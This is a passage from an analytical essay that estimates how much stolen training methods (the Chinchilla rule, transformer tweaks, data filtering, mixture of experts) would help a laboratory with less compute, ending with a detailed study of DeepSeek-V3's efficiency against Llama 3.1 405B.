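Suppose DeepMind had kept the rule secret and a rival with a tenth of GPT-3's training compute had stolen it. If the rival had been following the Kaplan rule exactly, the theft would have reduced the compute it needed by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.5 for a developer with as much compute as GPT-3 used.

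But many developers of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A rival that did so with a tenth of GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of 17.5 billion parameters on about 17 tokens per parameter. That is close to the best ratio, so the stolen rule would have saved it almost no compute. The 300-billion-token convention was a mistake only for developers that had enough compute to train much larger models.

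A developer training with 10²⁰ FLOP or less had little to gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, even if it had followed the Kaplan rule strictly. It would also have had trouble discovering the Kaplan rule's error, because the two rules give such similar results at that scale.

DeepMind used a lot of compute to establish the rule. Its 400 training runs took up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and the model that confirmed the rule took another 5.76 × 10²³. Yet Porian and colleagues later derived the same rule from models of no more than 901 million parameters. Each of their scaling experiments took 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and tuning the optimiser took another 2 × 10²⁰. One experiment and the tuning together took less than 0.2% of GPT-3's compute. They had the advantage of knowing which answer to expect, but a careful rival would have had enough compute to do the work. Stealing the rule would mainly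 have saved the rival the years before anyone realised that the older rule needed checking.

At GPT-3's training budget, a laboratory that stole the rule would have needed a trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion, but its model would have been smaller, with 51 billion parameters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so this model would have needed less than a third of GPT-3's compute to answer each question. The saving in training compute doesn't include this benefit, which matters most to a laboratory with few chips for serving its users.

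### Why developers now use far more data

Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter because of the compute needed to run models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer that expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, or about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on nearly 900 tokens per parameter, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). That paper gives another reason to prefer small models. A developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times, and each attempt takes less compute if the model is smaller.

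The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, shows how extra training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model. By the corrected formula, a model of about 20 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with roughly half the training compute. But the smaller model takes about a third as much compute to run, so after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved matches the extra compute used in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, note that demand for a popular model can exceed billions of tokens a day.

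Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to check whether small models keep learning from so much text. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest, which had 150 million parameters, and at up to 1,000 in the larger ones. It fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios would predict, so the Llama 2 calculation probably makes the smaller model look somewhat better than it is.

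The best ratio of training data to model size now depends on how much use a developer expects its model to get. A rival with fewer customers than a leading laboratory would have to work out its own ratio, so the laboratory's current ratio would be less useful to steal than the 2022 rule.

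## Small architecture changes and data filtering, which also help small models

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule save more compute as training runs grow. Developers have also made many smaller changes to the transformer and to the text they train it on. If these changes work as well in small runs as in large ones, a rival short of chips could steal them and get their full value.

### Five changes at two model sizes

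Sanderson and colleagues tested five changes to the transformer. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep their average and spread steady, which speeds up training. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) encode word order by rotating the list of numbers that represents each token. The angle depends on the token's position, so a comparison of two tokens reflects the distance between them. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, which saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

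Multi-query attention and sparse attention reduce the memory or computation that attention needs. A transformer compares tokens in several ways at once and normally keeps a separate record of the earlier tokens for each way. Multi-query attention keeps one shared record instead, so the model needs much less memory when it writes text. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons for a passage of n tokens grows in proportion to n√n instead of n².

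Drawing mainly on earlier papers, Sanderson and colleagues classed layer normalisation, RoPE and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent. One of those two, multi-query attention, cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in its inventor's tests but left training time almost unchanged. The label "compute-dependent" therefore partly reflects where developers find a technique useful rather than how its training gain changes with compute.

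For their own experiment, they trained small versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. To get the compute-equivalent gain, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps a changed model needed to match the unchanged model's final loss. If the changed model never matched it, they compared how long the two models took to reach the changed model's best loss.

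| Change | Final loss, 50 million | Gain, 50 million | Final loss, 110 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
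| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention also cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. A rival with few chips would value that saving even though it isn't counted in the gain.

### Whether the gain really shrinks

Sanderson and colleagues stress that layer normalisation and RoPE helped at both sizes. But they call a technique compute-independent only if its gains are similar at both levels of compute, and 3.48 is not similar to 1.80. Taken at face value, the fall means that the three techniques help small models most, so stealing a secret of that kind would help a rival with fewer chips catch up.

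The fixed number of steps may explain the fall instead. Loss drops quickly early in training and slowly later, and a small model levels off sooner. Once the curve is nearly flat, even a slight improvement in loss saves many steps, while a larger improvement on a steep curve may save only a few. The final losses fit this explanation. The three techniques together lowered the loss by 3.8 per cent in the smaller model and by 7.2 per cent in the larger one, even though their benefit measured in steps roughly halved. The two sizes also differ in compute by a factor of only about 2.2, which is too narrow a range to establish a trend.

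The results for the less compute-intensive forms of attention are harder to interpret. In the larger model, sparse attention's final loss was well below the unchanged model's, so it must have matched that loss before the last step. Its gain should therefore be above 1, but the published figure is 0.96. Its final loss is also close to that of RoPE, which had a gain of 1.35. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to useful as the model roughly doubled in size, which is stronger evidence of scale-dependence than the published gain.

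Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency, but its loss was only 0.007 below the unchanged model's. The loss with FlashAttention, which doesn't change what attention computes, differed by 0.010, so the 0.007 difference could easily be chance.

Josephson (2025), a member of the same project's team, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributing perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain to compute-dependent techniques. The team's estimates from earlier papers imply a smaller share, 86 to 89 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues reached by a different method. Those estimates put the gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 times, from sparse attention at 4.8 to 7 and from mixture of experts at 7 to 11, compared with about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and RoPE.

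### Why small gains don't simply multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also measured single changes in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step from after attention to before it gave the largest gain, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the standard optimiser, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler optimiser. The factor was 1.44 for RoPE compared with the 2017 position scheme, and 1.17 for a newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships). Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 per cent.

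If these gains were independent, they would multiply, and the four changes that separate the modern transformer from the retro version would together give a gain of 3.55 times. The fitted curves give 1.33. For the whole move from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. This larger comparison includes the same four changes, which account for nearly all of its shortfall, so the two comparisons are not independent evidence.

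The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7 times, about a quarter less than the product. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was within 7 per cent of the product at both sizes. So combined gains probably fall short, but by less than the comparison of 7.9 with 21.7 suggests.

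Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components from the same period work better together. An old component may do more harm in a modern design than it did in its original one, in which case testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each. The same mismatch could affect a thief who adds a stolen component to a different design.

A leading laboratory's advantage may well consist of many such components. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of about 2 times and occasionally one of about 10 times. Ten stolen improvements of 1.2 times would give a combined improvement of 6.2 times if they multiplied fully, or about 3.4 times if they fell short by the same proportion, on a logarithmic scale, as the move from the LSTM did.

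The fitted curves also suggest that the value of such a package changes little with scale. The exponents are 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro version, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by only about 10 per cent. On those figures, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about nine-tenths of the leader's gain. The models in this comparison had at most 29 million parameters, but it is still better evidence that the gain is nearly constant than Sanderson and colleagues' test of two sizes is that the gain shrinks.

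### Optimisers and the effect of tuning

Newer optimisers seemed to be a clearer example of a gain that shrinks with scale. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, using that parameter's recent corrections. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a table and adjust them together. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers reach the same loss up to twice as fast as AdamW, or even faster.

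Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many claimed improvements over AdamW relied on a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned every optimiser equally carefully, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in the smallest models and 1.1 times in the largest. Extrapolating from fitted curves, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

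Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute such declines to poor settings in the larger models. The best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, by an amount that depends on the optimiser. They worked out the rule for each optimiser, so that a developer can tune a small model and use the rule to set up a large one. They also weakened weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, in proportion to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage soon disappeared when they left the settings unscaled.

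Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute. Wen and colleagues tuned their smaller models exhaustively but extrapolated the settings for the largest. They checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, so a slightly worse setting for Muon could have produced some of the decline. Neither experiment used models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Another team had already trained a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method can work at that scale but not how much compute it saves there.

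Wen and colleagues also found that the advantage of Muon, SOAP and a similar optimiser grew as they trained a model of a given size on more text. Developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so these optimisers may help them more than the standard comparison suggests. A thief would need both the optimiser and the rule for scaling its settings. A rival that copied Muon without the rule might see Muon's advantage fade as its models grew, and conclude that the method works only in small runs.

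### How much progress came from data

Better training data may have contributed more to progress at small scale than all these changes together. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but also saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that more easily than techniques that need ever larger training runs.

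*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of data by fixing the training method and varying only the choice of text. The text came from 240 trillion tokens collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The best recipe extracts the text from each page, removes spam and duplicates, and scores every document with a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words. It keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of those collected. Human judgements of quality were a poor guide to which documents improve a model.

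A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with this recipe scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much training compute, and the two did about equally well across 53 tasks. Some of that saving comes from Meta's choice to train Llama 3 8B on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, rather than from data quality. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who used the same dataset throughout and split compute optimally between model size and amount of text would need only about 2.6 times as much compute to reach Llama 3's predicted loss as to reach the other model's.

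Patel and Han estimated the contribution of data over a longer period in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Their datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, for which a classifier selected text it predicted would improve a model. They estimated gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model recipes between 2019 and 2025, or 1.51 and 1.24 times a year.

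Here too, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The best data and the best recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from the recipe gives 44. Patel and Han describe the two sources of progress as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores, but effects that add in test scores need not produce compute savings that multiply. A rival that already had modern model recipes would therefore have gained less from the data than the figure of 12 implies.

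The choice of tests also affects the result. Patel and Han used ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on each model's own dataset would not have been comparable. One reader replied that they should have compared how well the models predict text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the benchmarks favour training on ordinary English prose. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would favour quite different data.

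Gundlach and colleagues interpret the results of Li and colleagues as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. That is much less than 12, but the comparison used runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, while Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹. Differences in the datasets or the tests could explain the gap, or better data could help less in larger runs.

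### When filtering stops helping

Filtering has benefits, but it also removes text that a model could have learned from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured both effects in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest about 2 per cent. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as necessary.

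The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on almost any of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long the training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and this happened sooner in larger models.

Mohri and colleagues also added junk documents, with their words in random order, to the training data. These harmed the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters ended up doing better with most amounts of this text than with none. "France" and "Paris" still occur together in a scrambled sentence, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

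A simplified mathematical model accounts for this. Suppose that the text mixes k unrelated tasks and that the model can represent r independent patterns. The lowest error it can reach is

unpredictable noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. If r is at least k, every term after the noise is zero, so the junk does no harm. If r is smaller, junk patterns can take up capacity that useful ones need.

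The compute needed for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text depends on how much text there is. With the sample of 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text filtered by the RefinedWeb method, which keeps 13 per cent, after about one pass through the data, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Having 15 times as much text therefore raised the compute needed about 150-fold.

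Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to all 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so the true figure could be very different. The estimate also applies only to dense transformers and to filtering by the RefinedWeb method.

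Forethought cites this work as evidence that some improvements may give little benefit at the frontier. The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP doesn't support that conclusion for present training runs, because even the largest use far too little compute for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. It does suggest that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows, and that strict filters are most useful to labs with less compute.

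Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a rival training with 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5.3 trillion tokens, so it could go through the 3.8 trillion that Li and colleagues selected 1.4 times on average. A leader with 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 16 trillion and would have to go through the same text more than four times. Earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes, so the leader would do better to accept some lower-quality text, while the rival could keep the strict filter.

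### What a stolen data recipe would give a small laboratory

A rival that stole a filtering method could apply it to Common Crawl without stealing any text. If the leader had tuned the method for a much larger run, the rival could make the filter stricter by raising the score a document needs to pass. The saving in compute would then be at least as large for the rival as for the leader, so filtering is one of the few techniques that could narrow a gap in compute as well as cancel a lead in methods.

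The gain from stealing depends on what the rival already has. The twelvefold improvement is between public datasets from 2019 and those from 2025, and a rival can download the newer ones. Stealing would add only the difference between the leader's private recipe and the best public one, which nobody outside the leading laboratories has measured. If private recipes improve as fast as public ones did, at 1.51 times a year, a two-year lead would amount to about a 2.3-fold improvement.

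The rival might also find a good filter on its own. Li and colleagues found that ten datasets ranked in largely the same order when tested on models with 400 million parameters as on models with 7 billion, with a correlation of 0.84. Each small test took about 26 hours on a single advanced chip, compared with 3,700 chip-hours for each larger one. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could run several hundred of the small tests. Stealing a filter would mainly save it the time and labour of trying many that don't work.

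In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han quote Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that automated researchers could do much of this work by testing one dataset after another. If so, a stolen filter would save a rival less time as AI systems took over more of the rival's research.

Newer data recipes may be harder for rivals to use. Patel and Han didn't study text written by other models or by paid experts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A rival that learned how a leader commissions expert work and generates text would still have to pay the experts and would need chips to run the models that write the text.

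## DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model trained with a tenth of the compute

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that beat Meta's largest model on most tests and took about a tenth of the compute to train. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, with slower links between chips. American export rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to China until October 2023. V3 is a well-documented case of what a laboratory can do with good methods and restricted chips. Most of its saving probably came from mixture of experts (MoE), a technique that helps more as training runs grow.

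### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek's main answer to a shortage of computing power was to use only a small part of the model for each token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and does much of the arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that 58 of V3's 61 layers have 257 smaller networks instead, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 against the token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. If u is the list of numbers that represents the token, the output is

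u + S(u) + g₁F₁(u) + … + g₈F₈(u)

where S is the shared expert, F₁ to F₈ are the chosen experts, and the weights g are their scores, rescaled to add up to 1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, on any one token.

A router may send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, which is added to its score only when the router chooses which experts to use. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. In tests at two model sizes, this cut the error in predicting text by 0.4 and 0.6 per cent compared with the penalty.

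Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory by shrinking the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps while it writes text. V3 compares tokens in 128 ways at once, and standard attention would store two lists of 128 numbers for each way, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores one compressed list, c, and rebuilds the two kinds of record, k and v, from it:

c = W₀h, k = W₁c, v = W₂c

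Here h represents the token, and each W is a table of numbers that the model learns in training. MLA stores the 512 numbers in the compressed list and another 64 for the token's position. This total of 576 is about 57 times smaller than 32,768, so the same chips can serve more users or handle longer texts.

DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers, and chips can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can make all the numbers that share its scale less precise. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test, so it moved the running totals to a more precise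 part of the chip at short intervals. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive operations, including attention and the router, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of that from 16-bit training.

The last shortage was of bandwidth between chips. The experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to be sent between chips. On DeepSeek's cluster this communication took about as long as the computation, so chips that waited for it would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has the chips compute on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. Links inside a server carried 3.2 times as much data per second as links between servers, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and used the faster internal links to pass it on to the right chips. It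 also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes each decision in the design as fitted to the limits of the hardware.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For an MoE model such as V3, N counts only the active parameters. Meta and DeepSeek have also published their chip hours.

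| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Chip hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| FLOP per chip per second | 330 trillion | 340 trillion | 1.04 |

The ratios for compute and chip hours agree because the two companies' chips worked at almost the same rate. 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally as FLOPs, so using 8-bit numbers could alone have made DeepSeek's chips up to twice as productive as Meta's, which used 16 bits. The overhead of running scattered experts apparently offset that advantage. DeepSeek's engineering kept its H800s about as productive as Meta's better-connected H100s, and nearly all the saving came from doing less arithmetic on each token.

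DeepSeek used its own testing software to compare the two models before either was trained as a chat assistant. V3 scored 87.1 against Llama's 84.4 on the exam questions of MMLU, 61.6 against 49.0 on competition mathematics and 65.2 against 54.9 on a programming test. Llama did better on some tests of reading and common sense, and was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548 for V3. Qiu and colleagues calculated that a 2 per cent change in loss is worth 40 per cent in compute. If the same rate applies here, Llama's 1.1 per cent advantage is worth about 20 per cent more compute, and V3's compute-equivalent gain over Llama, measured by loss, is between nine and ten times.

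### Other explanations for the saving

V3's lead on mathematics and programming may come partly from its training text, in which DeepSeek increased the share of both subjects over its previous model. Meta also used plenty of such text. About 25 per cent of its tokens were mathematics and reasoning, and 17 per cent were code. But selected text doesn't help every model equally. When Meta finished training on high-quality mathematics and code, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 24 per cent higher on school mathematics problems, while the 405-billion-parameter model's score barely changed.

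Some training choices raise test scores while barely improving loss. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. In a trial on a model with 229 billion total parameters, this raised its score on a programming test from 44.5 to 53.7, while its loss on the Pile fell only from 0.658 to 0.657.

DeepSeek also reportedly trained on the outputs of American models. Those outputs could explain the results above only if they were in the pretraining text, because DeepSeek ran the tests on the base model, before the later training that turned it into a chat assistant. DeepSeek used reasoning examples from its own R1 model in that later training, so they can't explain the results either.

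Meta cautiously chose a dense model over MoE for Llama to keep training stable, although researchers had published the idea of MoE years earlier. DeepSeek had already trained a large MoE model, DeepSeek-V2, and reports that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes. Meta probably lacked DeepSeek's confidence and practical skill in training such models. Such know-how would be worth stealing even when the underlying idea is public.

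The 2.788 million chip hours exclude earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek tested its balancing method, its extra prediction target and its 8-bit arithmetic, each on models of two sizes. If it trained every version separately, these tests took twelve runs totalling about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the compute in the final run. Failed ideas and smaller trials would add to this total, and a rival that stole the finished recipe could skip all these experiments.

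### How the gain from mixture of experts changes with scale

Early results gave no clear answer. In Google's *Switch Transformers* (2021), an MoE model with 64 experts needed 60,000 training steps to match the performance that a dense model with the same compute per token reached in 450,000, a gain of 7.5 times. It took one-seventh as long in elapsed time. But a small dense model trained for that many steps is a weak baseline, since a larger one would use the compute better. The MoE model was 2.5 times as fast as a dense model with 3.5 times as much compute per token.

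Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, then found that the benefit shrinks as models grow. They trained 168 models with up to 512 experts, each on 130 billion tokens regardless of size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attribute the shrinking benefit to this fixed amount of text. MoE models need more text than dense ones to perform well, so keeping the amount fixed as models grow holds them back more. Krajewski and colleagues cite *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) for a similar decline, and that paper also used a fixed amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

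When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of text grow with compute, the advantage of MoE models over dense ones grew too. They also divided the experts into smaller ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. They estimate that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. Recalculating from their printed constants gives about 20 times at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP but around 30 times at 5 × 10²⁵. Rounding in the constants could explain the lower second figure. Their MoE runs all used less than about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimate for large runs is a long extrapolation.

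Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and tuned the settings separately for dense and MoE models. Their fitted formula is, in slightly simplified form,

gain = (A + 0.0163)^p

p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²

where A is the share of experts active for each token, C is training compute, and G measures how finely the experts are divided (twice the model's width divided by the width of an expert). With 3.1 per cent of experts active, G = 12 and C = 10²², the gain is 7.2. As a check, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two ended within about 0.01 of each other in loss, and the MoE model had a slightly higher average test score, though it did much worse on one set of reasoning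 problems.

For V3, the formula's A is 0.035, because nine of the model's 257 experts are active, and G is 2 × 7,168 ÷ 2,048 = 7.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain of V3's expert layout over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.7 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.3 |
| 10²² | 6.7 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 12 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 15 |

The predicted 12-fold gain is close to the 11.5-fold difference in compute between V3 and Llama. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the experiments behind the formula stopped at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and V3 and Llama differ in more than the use of MoE. Still, MoE alone could plausibly explain most of DeepSeek's compute saving.

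The two teams' estimates at 10²⁰ FLOP differ by a factor of about four. Tian and colleagues point out that the Krajewski team used sparser models and the same training settings throughout. Putting the sparser layout into the Tian formula raises the gain only to about 5.5, so the difference in tuning looks more important. Both teams find that the gain rises slowly with compute.

### Why a smaller training run was enough

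DeepSeek gained most from MoE, although it had a tenth of its rivals' compute and Josephson et al. class MoE as compute-dependent. One might have expected such a technique to be of little use to a laboratory with that much less compute.

V3's training run was small only compared with those of its rivals. It used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much compute as GPT-3 and about 90 times as much as the largest model that Tian and colleagues trained. Their formula gives a fourfold gain even for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP.

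The slow growth of MoE's gain with compute matters just as much. For V3's layout, the gain rises by about 25 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, while the headline figures of Krajewski and colleagues imply about 15 per cent. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplied by 2.4 over the same increase. Although both techniques are scale-dependent, a laboratory that stole them and had a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore get 80 to 87 per cent of the leader's gain from MoE, but only about 40 per cent of its gain from the transformer.

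MoE reduces arithmetic but not the number of parameters that a developer must store. At 8 bits each, V3's parameters fill 671 gigabytes, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Holding V3 therefore takes at least nine H800s, whereas a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one. DeepSeek serves V3 from groups of at least 32 chips to process prompts and 320 to generate answers. A laboratory with a few dozen chips would benefit much less from the recipe than a FLOP count suggests, and it would have little use for DualPipe if its models fit inside one server.

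DeepSeek may not have been very short of chips either. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites unconfirmed reports that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guesses that the major American companies had two to three times as many. On those numbers, V3's training cluster was about 4 per cent of DeepSeek's chips, which left far more for experiments than the famous figure of $6 million for the final run suggests. (DeepSeek obtained that figure by pricing its chip hours at $2 each.)

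### Scarcity or an ordinary point on the curve

Commentators drew opposite lessons from V3. Some credited its innovations to scarce compute. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

Amodei replied that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. The American models closest to V3 in performance were about a year older, and he judges that V3 was behind them by a factor of two on the scaling curve. A model of V3's quality should then have cost about eight times less to train than they did. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is $45 million, which fits his statement that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions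 of dollars. He calls DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive", but expects American companies to make the same savings and spend them on better models. Richer laboratories would then keep their advantage in chips, and export controls would matter more.

This argument comes from the head of a competitor who was already campaigning for tighter controls, and it depends on a guessed trend and an unpublished training cost. It is also much weaker when V3 is compared with Llama 3.1. If costs fall fourfold a year, they should have fallen by a factor of 1.8 in the five months between the two releases, far less than the 11-fold gap between the models. Meta's choice of a dense model could account for most of the remaining difference. V3 may well have been ordinary compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's unpublished work but far ahead of what Meta had published.

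The technical record supports the scarcity argument for part of the design. The limit of four servers per token, the processing units reserved for communication and the correction for imprecise addition all deal with weaknesses in DeepSeek's hardware. A laboratory with better chips had less reason to invent them and would gain less by copying them. But these measures mostly kept the chips busy. The large saving came from MoE, which every developer has a reason to want and which Google had developed without any shortage of chips. Scarcity probably made DeepSeek quicker to push MoE to its limits.

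DeepSeek also published its recipe, so richer laboratories could apply it to larger runs. Under the formula of Tian and colleagues, V3's expert layout would multiply dense-equivalent compute by 15 for a developer with Llama's budget, compared with 12 for DeepSeek. Sharing the method would not change the difference in chips, but it would slightly widen the gap in dense-equivalent compute.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

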